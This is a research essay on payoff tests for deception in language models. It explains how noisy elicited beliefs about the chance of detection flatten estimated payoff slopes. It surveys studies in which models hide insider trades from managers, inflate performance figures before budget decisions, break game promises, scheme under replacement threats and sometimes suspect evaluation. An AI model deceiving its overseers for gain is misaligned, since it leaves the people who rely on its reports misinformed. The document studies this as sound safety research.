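# How noisy measurements of a language model's beliefs can hide its sensitivity to payoffs

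## Why a payoff test needs to know what the model believes

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text is likely to continue. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, as well as "agents", which carry out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. In experiments, these models sometimes mislead the people or programs they deal with. For example, they hide an insider trade from a fictional manager, announce one move in a game and play another, or overstate a performance figure before a budget decision. Knowing why they do this helps predict whether they will do it elsewhere. A model that misleads to get something may do so whenever it stands to gain, but one that is acting out a story about a crooked trader may stop when the story changes.

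A payoff test tries to separate those possibilities. The experimenter changes how much the model would gain by deceiving and checks whether the rate of deception moves too. But the gain that can influence a model is the one it expects, and this depends on its beliefs, for instance on how likely it takes detection to be. Researchers usually find out those beliefs by asking, and a model's answers can differ from one asking to the next. If they differ enough, a model whose deception does follow payoffs will look indifferent to them. ("Belief" here means a degree of confidence that helps to account for what a model says and does. Nothing in the statistics requires models to believe things the way people do.)

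### Enacted and instrumental deception

Deception is *instrumental* when the model chooses it because it expects the deception to achieve a goal, and *enacted* when the model produces it because it fits the character or story the prompt suggests, regardless of what the model would gain. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript which kind occurred. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a system that flips two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on inside information and the other to decide whether it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time, the system makes the trade and then denies it, but the denial was not chosen for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov calls the corresponding mistake in research "utility misattribution", which means treating a preference for a false answer as evidence of deceit without showing that the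 advantage of misleading someone contributes to that preference.

His own experiments use a stock-trading scenario that can distinguish the two explanations. A model plays Alpha, an automated trader that receives a non-public tip about a merger, trades on it and then has to report to a manager called Amy. Both explanations predict that Alpha will hide the tip, but their predictions differ if the experimenter keeps the role, the tip and the manager the same and makes Alpha forfeit the profit by hiding the tip. Instrumental deception should then become rarer, since it no longer pays. Enacted deception should continue, because hiding the tip is still just as much in character for the trader.

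Sensitivity to payoffs shows that the expected gain helps to produce the lie, but it does not prove that the model has aims of its own, because a model that plays a greedy trader well will also play him as more tempted by a larger sum. Real models need not fit either description cleanly, and when Shkolnikov ran this variation on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the results fell in between. With positively worded questions, telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment kept the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen the increases were 9 and 4 points. If Alpha's stated objective had determined the answers, the instruction should have lowered the preference for concealment when concealment lost money. Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory, though, because his checks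 on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard in exactly those conditions. This matters for payoff tests because a model that has not taken in a payoff can produce the same data as one that ignores it.

### The expected gain from deceiving

Take a model that can either report honestly or lie. If it lies and nobody notices, it gains G compared with honesty. If somebody notices, it loses L compared with honesty. Let p be the probability of detection as the model sees it. The expected gain from deceiving is the value of deceiving minus the value of honesty, with the model's own probabilities as weights:

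V = (1 − p)G − pL = G − p(G + L)

V is positive as long as p is below G/(G + L), where the model is indifferent. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of strategic deception on this calculation. In its experiment, honesty earns 10 points, a successful deception 100 and a failed one −100, so G = 90, L = 110 and V = 90 − 200p. With these payoffs fixed, a model that puts the probability of detection at 10% expects to gain 70 points by deceiving. At 45% it is indifferent, and at 90% it expects to lose 90 points.

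The *payoff slope* is how much the rate of deception changes when the expected gain, or a belief that determines it, changes by one unit. The slope is zero for purely enacted deception, while for instrumental deception it is positive in V and therefore negative in p. The slope can vary, because a rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and because a model that just checks whether V is positive will change its behaviour only near V = 0.

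The formula also shows why an experimenter who varies the stakes but leaves out p can miss a model's sensitivity to payoffs. Adding one point to G adds only 1 − p points to V, and adding one point to L subtracts p points. Raising G by 10 points therefore raises V by 1 point for a model that puts the chance of detection at 90%, and by 9 points for a model that puts it at 10%. If a researcher plots deception against G alone, the line's slope is the payoff slope multiplied by 1 − p, which can be close to zero for a model that weighs payoffs carefully but expects to be caught.

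### Stated stakes and perceived payoffs

Xu and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this gap. Six models played a "security exploit" game with the payoffs above. The experimenters raised the true probability of detection from 0 to 1 in eleven steps, and each run lasted 50 rounds, during which the model could see the outcomes of its ten latest choices. They also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to give the model a fixed outlook on the risk. This outlook was confident (detection at most 10% likely), pessimistic (at least 90% likely) or middling (between 10% and 60% likely). Models with the confident prompt deceived in nearly every round, even when detection was nearly certain, while those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when detection was impossible. With the middling prompt, models deceived less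 as the true risk rose, but they often still deceived when it was above 45%.

In both the confident and the pessimistic runs, the models' choices match what the formula predicts from the prompted belief. Either set of choices would form a flat line if plotted against the true risk, which might lead someone to conclude that consequences do not matter to these models. However, a prompt that makes a model confident may also cast it as a reckless character, and acting out that character would explain the result just as well. The model also may not hold the belief it was instructed to have.

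A model's beliefs about its payoffs can differ from the experimenter's about more than detection. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports that, in a game where one player advises another, a model justified its advice by saying "This outcome is better for me" on items where its own payoffs were identical under both options. The paper interprets this explanation as a confabulation that suggests a habit of zero-sum reasoning. The example is a reason for caution about both self-reports and the assumption that a model believes its stated payoffs.

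It can also be unclear whose payoff counts. Shkolnikov told his models that Alpha's profits did not go to them and that their own performance was scored separately, then set the two against each other. Both changed the answers, but the score had the larger effect, about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma and 11 versus 3 for Qwen. He cautions that the models represented Alpha's payoff less reliably and that the two stakes were not comparable in size.

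A consequence has value only relative to something the model is pursuing. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 400 scenarios for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. It separately varied whether the prompt supplied a long-term goal and whether it applied pressure, such as a warning that the agent would be replaced if it failed. An explicit goal was the strongest driver of scheming, while pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without doing it. The same threat may therefore have very different weights in V, depending on what else the prompt has told the model to care about.

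Sometimes the model is never told the relevant fact. In the customer-service benchmark of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent has a business reason to deny a customer something the customer is owed. The benchmark first uses a neutral question to check that the agent knows what the customer is owed, and scores only the cases where it answers correctly. This belief check is useful, but it covers only the facts of the case. The customers also start with high, medium or low trust, which affects how readily they verify a claim and therefore how likely a lie is to be discovered. The agent never sees the trust value and has to guess it from the conversation. When lies are compared across trust levels, the true risk varies, but p may not change with it.

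### An experiment with budgets

One researcher came close to a clean payoff test during a short research sprint in 2026, which is described only in an informal write-up. OpenAI's GPT-5 played the lead analyst of a firm's domestic projects group, which competed for funding with an international group. Each group had a budget of $3 million. The prompt gave the model the long-term goal of prioritising US interests and asked it to write a self-evaluation that included a performance figure. Private data put the true figure at 71.3%. Other material let the model infer that the coming budget decision would favour its group only if it reported 90% or more. The researcher varied the proposed budget from $0 to $6 million in $500,000 steps and sampled 50 responses per condition. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked a response as dishonest if it inflated the figure.

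| Amount at stake | Dishonest when a loss threatened | Dishonest when a gain beckoned |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 28% | about 2% |
| $1.5 million | about 40% | about 12% |
| $2 million | about 44% | about 14% |
| $2.5 million | about 60% | about 20% |
| $3 million | about 64% | about 20% |

With only fifty runs behind each number, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 17% to 42% for a rate of 28%, and about 50% to 76% for a rate of 64%. The overall rise in the loss column is therefore hard to explain by chance, but the individual steps within it are not worth interpreting.

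Two controls make the case for instrumental deception stronger than the trend does. When the proposal left the budget at $3 million, GPT-5 never inflated the figure. It never did so either when the group stood to lose its whole budget but nothing in the context suggested that the self-evaluation would affect the decision. The role, the mission and the threat were all still there in that second control, and only the usefulness of lying had gone. A model that was merely playing a cornered manager should have gone on lying. (Zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, which is still far from 64%.)

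The researcher also compared two setups with the same stated outcomes, a budget of $4 million if the model lied and $3 million if it did not. GPT-5 lied in 26% of runs when it already had the $4 million and faced a cut, and in 2% when it had $3 million and could get a rise. The model was therefore not responding to the final budget alone.

Between $1 million and $3 million, GPT-5's deception rate rose by about 18 percentage points per million in the loss scenarios and by about 9 in the gain scenarios. GPT-5 may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or it may have thought discovery was less likely in the loss scenarios. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure what the model believed. The slope of deception against stakes alone is the payoff slope times 1 − p, where p is the model's estimate of the chance of discovery. If that estimate were 10% in the loss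 scenarios and 55% in the gain scenarios, the two slopes would differ by a factor of two even if the model valued money the same way in both. These probabilities are invented for illustration and may be far from what the model expected.

The design covers one scenario and one assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.0 showed the same asymmetry at higher rates, but two newer models did not, possibly because they suspected they were being tested. The tilt toward losses also does not appear in every study. In the tool-use tasks of *DecepEval* (2026), incentives produced the highest induced deception rate in eight of nine recent models, and pressure from adverse consequences produced the lowest in all seven models outside the DeepSeek family.

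### Experiments with incentives in games

Games offer tighter control because a payoff table sets the exact number of points at stake. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had models choose between two options, write a free-form message to the other player and then wait for that player's choice. No prompt told the model to deceive. The researchers counted a trial as a misrepresentation when the model announced one option after choosing the other. In Matching Pennies, one player wins at the other's expense, so a successful lie raises the liar's payoff. They compared this game with one in which every payoff is zero, and with a version of Matching Pennies in which the other player has already moved when the message arrives.

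In their results for eight models (a later version covers 18), each condition had 144 trials. Claude Opus misrepresented its choice 32 times in ordinary Matching Pennies, 4 times when all payoffs were zero and 5 times when the message came too late to matter. Five of the eight models lied significantly more in the ordinary game than in either comparison. The late message serves the same purpose as the control with no causal link in the budget experiment, and it provides good evidence that usefulness affects whether these models lie. However, it compares only two levels of usefulness, and the lying rate at the higher level depends on whether the model expects to be believed, which the experiment did not measure. A lie in Matching Pennies helps only if the other player believes it, so a model that expects disbelief has little reason to lie.

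*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the incentive more formally. In its games, each player makes a public promise and then acts in private. The "deception incentive" is the payoff from the best deviation minus the payoff from keeping the promise, assuming everyone else keeps theirs. Across nine models, six games and groups of three to five players, the models broke their promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. On average, they deviated 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, 38.4% when it would benefit them at the group's expense, and 19.3% when it would hurt both. The experimenters assigned the promises and told the models to maximise their payout, so these rates are better evidence of how models respond to a chance to profit than of any tendency to deceive unasked.

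The deception incentive assumes that others keep their word, but the model may not believe they will. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets $0. A player who does not gets $1 if somebody else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. If all the players have promised to volunteer, a model's deception incentive is $1. But if the model assigns probability p to all the others backing out, its expected gain in dollars from breaking its promise is 1 − 6p, which is negative when p exceeds one in six. A selfish model that was suspicious enough would therefore keep its promise, and a researcher who relied on the stated incentive would score that as giving up a profit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem, that some deviations that look self-destructive in their classification may be gambles on what the others will do.

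Comparisons between different games are even harder to interpret. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7% of trials of one game and 15.3% of another, but the games differ in their stories and available options as well as their payoffs. Changing the stakes through the prompt has a similar drawback. In *Lying to Win* (2026), no model deceived when the prompt contained no threat, and at most 1.28% of games involved deception when the prompt only defined losing. Some models deceived when threatened with shutdown, while GPT-4o stayed at 0% in every condition. Shutdown is a higher stake than losing a game, but it is also the start of a very familiar story about machines, so the increase in deception fits enacted deception about as well as instrumental deception.

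### From elicited beliefs to a payoff slope

Researchers usually elicit the model's beliefs, then regress deception on the expected gain computed from them. Economists use a similar method with people. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), buyers stated what they believed about a lottery and how much they would pay for it. Deceptive presentation raised both. When the analysis controlled for belief, belief had a significant effect on the price but the presentation no longer did, which suggests that the presentation worked by changing what buyers expected.

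With a language model, the researcher describes each case i and asks for the probability of detection. The answer is the *elicited belief*, written p̂ᵢ. Its target is the *latent belief* pᵢ, the unobserved degree of belief that best accounts for the model's answers and choices together. The elicited belief goes into the formula for the expected gain:

V̂ᵢ = Gᵢ − p̂ᵢ(Gᵢ + Lᵢ)

If there is doubt that the model values the outcomes as the prompt states them, the researcher can ask about G and L too. It is safer to observe the choice in a separate run, because, as *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) discusses for human subjects, eliciting a belief can distort the decision under study. The researcher then records Dᵢ, which is 1 if the model deceives and 0 if it does not, and fits

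Dᵢ = α + βV̂ᵢ + eᵢ

Here β is the estimated payoff slope, α is the rate of deception when the expected gain is zero, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the choice. With G = 90 and L = 110, an elicited probability of 20% gives V̂ = 50 and one of 60% gives V̂ = −30. If the model deceives in 40% of runs at V̂ = 50 and 24% at V̂ = −30, the slope is 16 percentage points over 80 points of expected gain, or 0.2 percentage points per point. A logistic curve often works better than a straight line because it keeps the predicted rate between 0 and 100%, but the logic is the same.

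Both versions use p̂ in place of the latent belief p. When G + L is 200, an error of 0.1 in p̂ changes V̂ by 20 points. Random errors of this kind bias the estimated slope toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation.

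## How much stated beliefs change between samples, wordings and contexts

The damage from measurement errors depends on their size, which researchers can estimate by asking a model about the same case more than once. The answers may differ because the model's words are sampled partly at random, because the question's wording or answer format changes, or because the surrounding text changes. Published figures range from near-perfect agreement to almost none, in large part because studies varied different things and compared different cases.

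### Random draws

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the program running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 1, a token with a probability of 30% comes up 30% of the time, while at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. If "20%" and "40%" are about equally probable as answers, repeated runs at temperature 1 will produce both.

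Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers more repeatable, but it hides the model's uncertainty without reducing it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the program returns the same token whether that token was slightly or much more probable than the alternatives. Results can also still vary at temperature 0. Messing cites work in which accuracy at that setting had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points because of differences in computing infrastructure.

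Numerical forecasts can be fairly steady. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting procedure five times on each of 50 events from Polymarket, a betting site. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the final probability had a standard deviation below 0.10 across runs for 94 to 96% of the events. The paper calls the forecasts largely reproducible, which seems fair for forecasting. A payoff test needs more precision, because it multiplies any error in the probability of detection by G + L. The procedure also builds each forecast from separately judged factors, which may reduce the variation, so asking for a probability directly could give noisier answers.

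The usual summary of such data is the share of the total variance that lies between cases, as opposed to between repeated answers about the same case. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested three forecasts with identical input for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance lay between survey responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. These were quality scores and not probabilities, and only about 55% of their variance lay between questions. The rest was noise from scoring the same thing again. (Another calculation in the same paper puts the noise lower, at 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini.)

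The contrast may be due more to the cases than to the models. Suppose repeated answers about any one case have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the model's average answers differ widely between cases, with a standard deviation of 0.30, then 93% of the total variance lies between cases. If the averages are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the share is 50%, even though the model is as noisy as before. Payoff tests can easily use cases that are too alike. In the budget experiment with GPT-5, only the sum at stake changed, so the model's estimate of the chance of discovery may have barely moved. If the researcher had asked for that estimate, noise might have made up most of the variation in the answers.

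### The branching experiment

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence they write influences the ones that follow, so a random difference early on can affect the final number. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much of the variation in stated probabilities comes from this randomness in the reasoning.

Smolin and Wilder tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, both at temperature 1, on 30 cases from each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one version of a survey experiment would produce a higher average outcome than another. For each case, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning, which they call prefixes. The prompt asked how likely the event was and told the model to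 provide its reasoning, but did not ask for a number. From each prefix, they then sampled five independent answers to a question that did ask for a numerical probability. Each model therefore gave 25 answers per case, or 750 per domain.

One can write answer r, given after prefix k in case i, as

p̂ᵢₖᵣ = mᵢ + bᵢₖ + eᵢₖᵣ

Here mᵢ is the model's average answer for the case, bᵢₖ is how far that piece of reasoning moved the answer away from the average, and eᵢₖᵣ is the scatter that remains among answers following the same reasoning. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation within a case that goes with the reasoning:

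ICC = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(e))

The ICC would be 0 if the reasoning made no difference to the number the model gives, and 1 if the reasoning fully determined it. Smolin and Wilder found values typically around 0.5, so about half of the disagreement among answers to the same case came from differences in the sampled reasoning, and half arose after the reasoning was finished. Because the ICC is a proportion, it does not measure the size of the disagreement, and a value of 0.5 could describe answers that vary by two percentage points or by forty.

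Not all of this variation should be treated as measurement error, because a run that reasons its way to 20% may well act on that belief. Smolin and Wilder tested this in a second experiment. They sampled 20 reasoning prefixes per case and, after each one, asked the model 16 questions: three about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision. They then used the probability answers to predict the decisions, and vice versa. Answers given after a different prefix for the same case usually had some predictive value, so separate runs have a good deal in common. Answers given after the same prefix generally predicted better, sometimes substantially, so some of the reasoning's effect on stated beliefs carries over into choices.

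This is a problem for payoff tests that take the belief from one run and the action from another, which researchers do to keep the belief question from influencing the choice. Suppose the model makes its decision after reasoning j, with a belief of mᵢ + bᵢⱼ, and answers the belief question in a separate run after reasoning k, reporting mᵢ + bᵢₖ + eᵢₖᵣ. The reported belief then differs from the one behind the action by bᵢₖ − bᵢⱼ + eᵢₖᵣ, which has variance 2Var(b) + Var(e). If the question and the decision followed the same reasoning, the b terms would cancel and the variance would be only Var(e). With an ICC of 0.5, Var(b) equals Var(e), so using separate runs triples the variance of the difference.

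If answers about one case have a standard deviation of 0.10, the typical gap is about 0.07 with shared reasoning and 0.12 with separate runs. At G + L = 200, these gaps amount to 14 and 24 points of expected gain. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the effect of the reasoning carries over fully into the decision and that the remaining scatter comes only from reporting. Asking the question many more times would estimate the average mᵢ more precisely, but it would not show what belief the run that made the decision had reached.

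Tests for lying have a similar problem. One test, which Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, uses a neutral question to record the model's belief, then repeats the question under pressure, such as a threat or a role-play framing. If the two answers conflict, another model examines the response for possible deception. When a model's answers vary between runs, some of these conflicts will be due to chance.

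### Wording and answer format

Repeating the same prompt measures only sampling noise, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains, so it cannot show how much the model's answers depend on the prompt's wording. A new phrasing gives the model different text to continue, which changes the probabilities of the possible answers even at temperature 0.

Light rewording usually has little effect on stated confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two near-identical requests for a confidence score between 0 and 1, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries. The scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, which is high but leaves roughly a quarter of the variance in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Some of that quarter is presumably sampling noise. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) used four sets of factual questions and found that the wording of the confidence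 request mattered more than the wording of the answer request. Its robustness score averaged 0.913 when the confidence request was reworded and 0.986 when the answer request was. Having the model express its confidence in verbal phrases changed the results more than changing the numerical scale or swapping single words.

Changing the answer format can affect measured confidence far more. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured confidence in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and through a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The three measures should correlate strongly if they reflect one stable degree of confidence, and the paper set 0.60 as the minimum correlation. Numbers and labels correlated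 at 0.13, labels and choices at 0.25, and numbers and choices at −0.07.

Part of the explanation is that the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything else. That doesn't explain everything, because the model also declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which it had stated a confidence of at least 90. Under those scoring rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the probability of being right exceeds two thirds. The same lack of variation would be a serious problem in a payoff test, because if a model answers "95%" to every question about detection, the researcher can't relate differences in its stated beliefs to differences in its behaviour.

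One remedy is to ask for several estimates at once. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared asking for a single probability with asking for five weighted ones, using up to 240 pairs of everyday statements and 15 configurations (each a model with its settings and means of access). For each pair, the model judged how likely one statement was given the other, before and after reading a further sentence that should raise or lower the probability. Averaging the five weighted estimates made extreme answers less common in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations it also made the probabilities respond less to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points.

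Jhang also varied whether the new sentence was introduced as something the model had "learned" or as something that "someone said". Across configurations, both versions moved the probability in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. The "someone said" version moved it less in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A smaller movement is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence. But in the seven configurations for which Jhang reports movements in the wrong direction, hearsay also led to more of them, which its weakness as evidence doesn't justify. Prompts in deception experiments often mention oversight in passing, and it may matter whether the model reads that the logs are audited or that a colleague said they are.

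### Shifts and reorderings

Only some effects of wording can distort a payoff slope. Some wordings shift the answers to all cases by the same amount, and others change which cases get high answers and which get low ones. The invented figures below show the chance of detection that a model might state for four cases under three wordings.

| Case | Original wording | Wording that adds 10 points | Wording that reorders |
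|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| D | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Correlation with original | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A researcher who compared only the averages would worry about the uniform shift and miss the reordering. The uniform shift moves the average by ten points but preserves every difference between cases. If all the cases have the same G + L, the regression line moves sideways and its slope stays the same. The reordering leaves the average unchanged but changes how the cases are ordered, which the slope depends on.

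Even a uniform shift in the stated probability is harmless only under that condition. Raising the stated probability by ten percentage points lowers the estimated gain by 20 when G + L is 200 but by only 2 when it is 20. So in an experiment that varies the stakes, a uniform shift in probability changes V̂ by different amounts in different cases. If the experiment also assigns different wordings to cases at random, each wording's shift adds more random error.

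*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the models it tested became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question contained a phrase that invites agreement. This resembles a uniform shift, but the study measured only yes/no answers, so it does not show how much a stated probability would change. Replacing a word with its opposite made answers particularly inconsistent, so asking in one place whether a lie will be discovered and in another whether it will go unnoticed may produce inconsistent answers.

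Reports that a model's stated beliefs are robust often rest on averages. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with four paraphrases of a prompt and found that summary measures of the quality of its stated confidence barely changed. This is reassuring for anyone who needs those summaries, but they can stay the same while stated confidence rises in some cases and falls in others.

Messing's statistical model separates a wording's overall effect from its interaction with particular items. In his analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and all the terms involving wording together contributed 2.7% of the variance. In an analysis of safety ratings, wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, though its interaction with the choice of rating model added 12.4%. These percentages describe the variance of an average over all items, in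 which errors on individual items largely cancel out. Messing notes that noise between repeated calls was large for single items in the safety ratings but still contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. A payoff slope relies on differences between single cases, so it doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

When answers are categories, even trivial changes can reorder cases. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) examined methods for deciding, yes or no, whether a model knows the answer to a question. Shuffling the answer options could reduce a method's agreement with itself to around 40%.

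### Earlier turns and added assumptions

A model conditions on everything in its context, including earlier questions, its own replies and any role it was assigned. It should change its beliefs when the context contains relevant evidence. A change is a problem when the added text is irrelevant to the question, or when the resulting answers cannot all be right.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for probabilities that contradict one another by using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two events must occur and a model gives them probabilities of 60% and 50%. Someone who bought a ticket on each event for 0.60 and 0.50, with each ticket paying 1 if its event occurs, would spend 1.10 and get back 1. The researchers built 30 scenarios from questions about future events, ten for each of three rules: the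 probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 100%, a broader event must be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

The violation rate exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule when each question was asked in a separate chat. It fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B when the related questions shared a chat. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation common to all chats.

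The counts include violations of any size, so they do not show how much noise there is. Coherence within a chat also does not show that the answers are closer to the beliefs that guide the model's choices, because the model can see its earlier answers and make later ones fit them. An odd first answer may therefore skew the later ones.

Beliefs can also go wrong as evidence accumulates. Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes with known measurement probabilities, so they could compute the right answer with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. Five models that answered without reasoning were far from the right answer after a few measurements. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to it. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at first but well once it could run code. *Invisibilization as a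 Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports similar competence in problems about drawing chips from urns, where nine of ten configurations combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. The exception, Haiku 4.5, had a median error in its initial beliefs equivalent to about four percentage points for a probability near 50%.

These problems state all the relevant numbers. When those numbers are missing, a model's own output can change its beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its belief to drift in a known direction, because it should already have made any change it could foresee. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments with simple random data in which language models broke this rule. The paper itself tracks how a model's predictions change as it conditions on its own earlier outputs.

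Stated beliefs also change under outside pressure. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) put models through several rounds of persuasion and found that when an answer eventually changed, confidence had declined step by step. Asking for a confidence score along with each answer made answers easier to overturn in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by 18.7 percentage points on average. This effect is another reason not to elicit the belief in the middle of the run under study.

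Text that carries no evidence can have a similar effect. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen open models on true statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. They then put 100 invented statements before each question, such as one placing the made-up city of Norminsk in the made-up country of Jamoates. The models stopped accepting up to 36.3% of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction, like the location of Bikini Bottom, had a smaller effect. The test counted answers only as "True" or "Not True" and ran at temperature 0, so it did not measure stated probabilities or sampling noise. Payoff tests often include many invented firms, managers and mergers, so it would be useful to know whether such material also changes stated probabilities.

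Personas may matter less than one would expect. Jhang cites ProbCOPA (2026), which collected probabilities for 210 everyday inferences from eight reasoning models. Different personas and temperatures had only limited effects on those probabilities. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, however, prompts that dictated an outlook on risk turned deception almost completely on or off.

### Whether stronger models are steadier

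Stronger models are more consistent on several measures. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decisions to nine models in three forms that are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. In one example, they told the model to act if the probability of the event was at least 33.3%, told it that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would gain two points or lose one. Weaker models started acting at different degrees of belief depending on the form, and often required more confidence before accepting a bet. These differences were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they show in detail. *Calibration Is Not Enough* likewise found that models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble staying consistent.

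Other results show a less clear pattern. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared beliefs elicited under different descriptions of the task. On one measure, where higher scores mean less stability, Llama averaged 15.2, GPT with minimal reasoning 6.2 and GPT with high reasoning 4.9, but the confidence intervals overlap. On another measure, applied to heart disease data, Llama was about as stable as GPT with high reasoning and appeared more stable than GPT with minimal reasoning. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less stable. They concluded that model size alone did not explain the differences.

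More capable models also seem to avoid some kinds of instability but not others. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, even Gemini 2.5 Pro was often incoherent across separate chats. In Jhang's study, hearsay had a clear effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though they may simply have been discounting it sensibly. The only two configurations without a clear effect were gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5-4B. The branching experiment tested variation between pieces of reasoning only in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so it doesn't show whether the strongest models would vary less.

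### Beliefs about being caught

No published study seems to have measured how much a model's stated probability of detection, oversight or reward varies. The figures above are about trivia, medical cases, forecasts, games and everyday inferences.

The closest available measure is how often models mention that they might be in a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) used a judging model to flag reasoning that treated the interaction as an evaluation rather than a genuine task. The rate of flagged reasoning stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. It averaged 2.7% when a cue about preferences came from the user and 0.9% when it came through a tool, and the difference was almost nine percentage points for two models, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling. So the channel through which information arrives can affect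 whether a model mentions a possible test. But these rates don't measure the probability a model assigns to being tested, because a model might put it at 30% and never mention it.

Stated beliefs about detection may be noisier than most of those in the studies above. The urn problems supply every number the model needs, and a forecasting question can draw on a large public record. A typical deception scenario gives the stakes and perhaps a hint about who reads the reports, but the model has to estimate the chance of discovery itself. A researcher running a payoff test would therefore need to measure the noise in answers to the detection question, with the same model and scenarios, instead of taking a figure from forecasting or trivia.

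## How random error flattens the payoff slope

A payoff slope measures how much deception changes as stated beliefs change. Random error spreads the stated beliefs over a wider range without making deception vary more, so the line fitted to the data is flatter.

### Attenuation in the simplest case

Suppose the payoffs are the same in every case, so that only the model's belief about detection varies, and the rate of deception falls in a straight line as that belief rises:

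Dᵢ = α + βpᵢ + uᵢ

Here β is the payoff slope with respect to the latent belief (a negative number) and uᵢ is everything else that affects the choice. The researcher sees only the elicited belief, p̂ᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ. The error eᵢ is *classical* if it averages zero and is independent of both pᵢ and uᵢ. With many cases, the fitted slope tends to the covariance of stated belief and deception divided by the variance of stated belief. The error adds nothing to the covariance, because it is unrelated to anything that affects the choice, but it does add to the variance:

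Cov(p̂, D) = βVar(p)

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + Var(e)

fitted slope → β × Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(e)) = βλ

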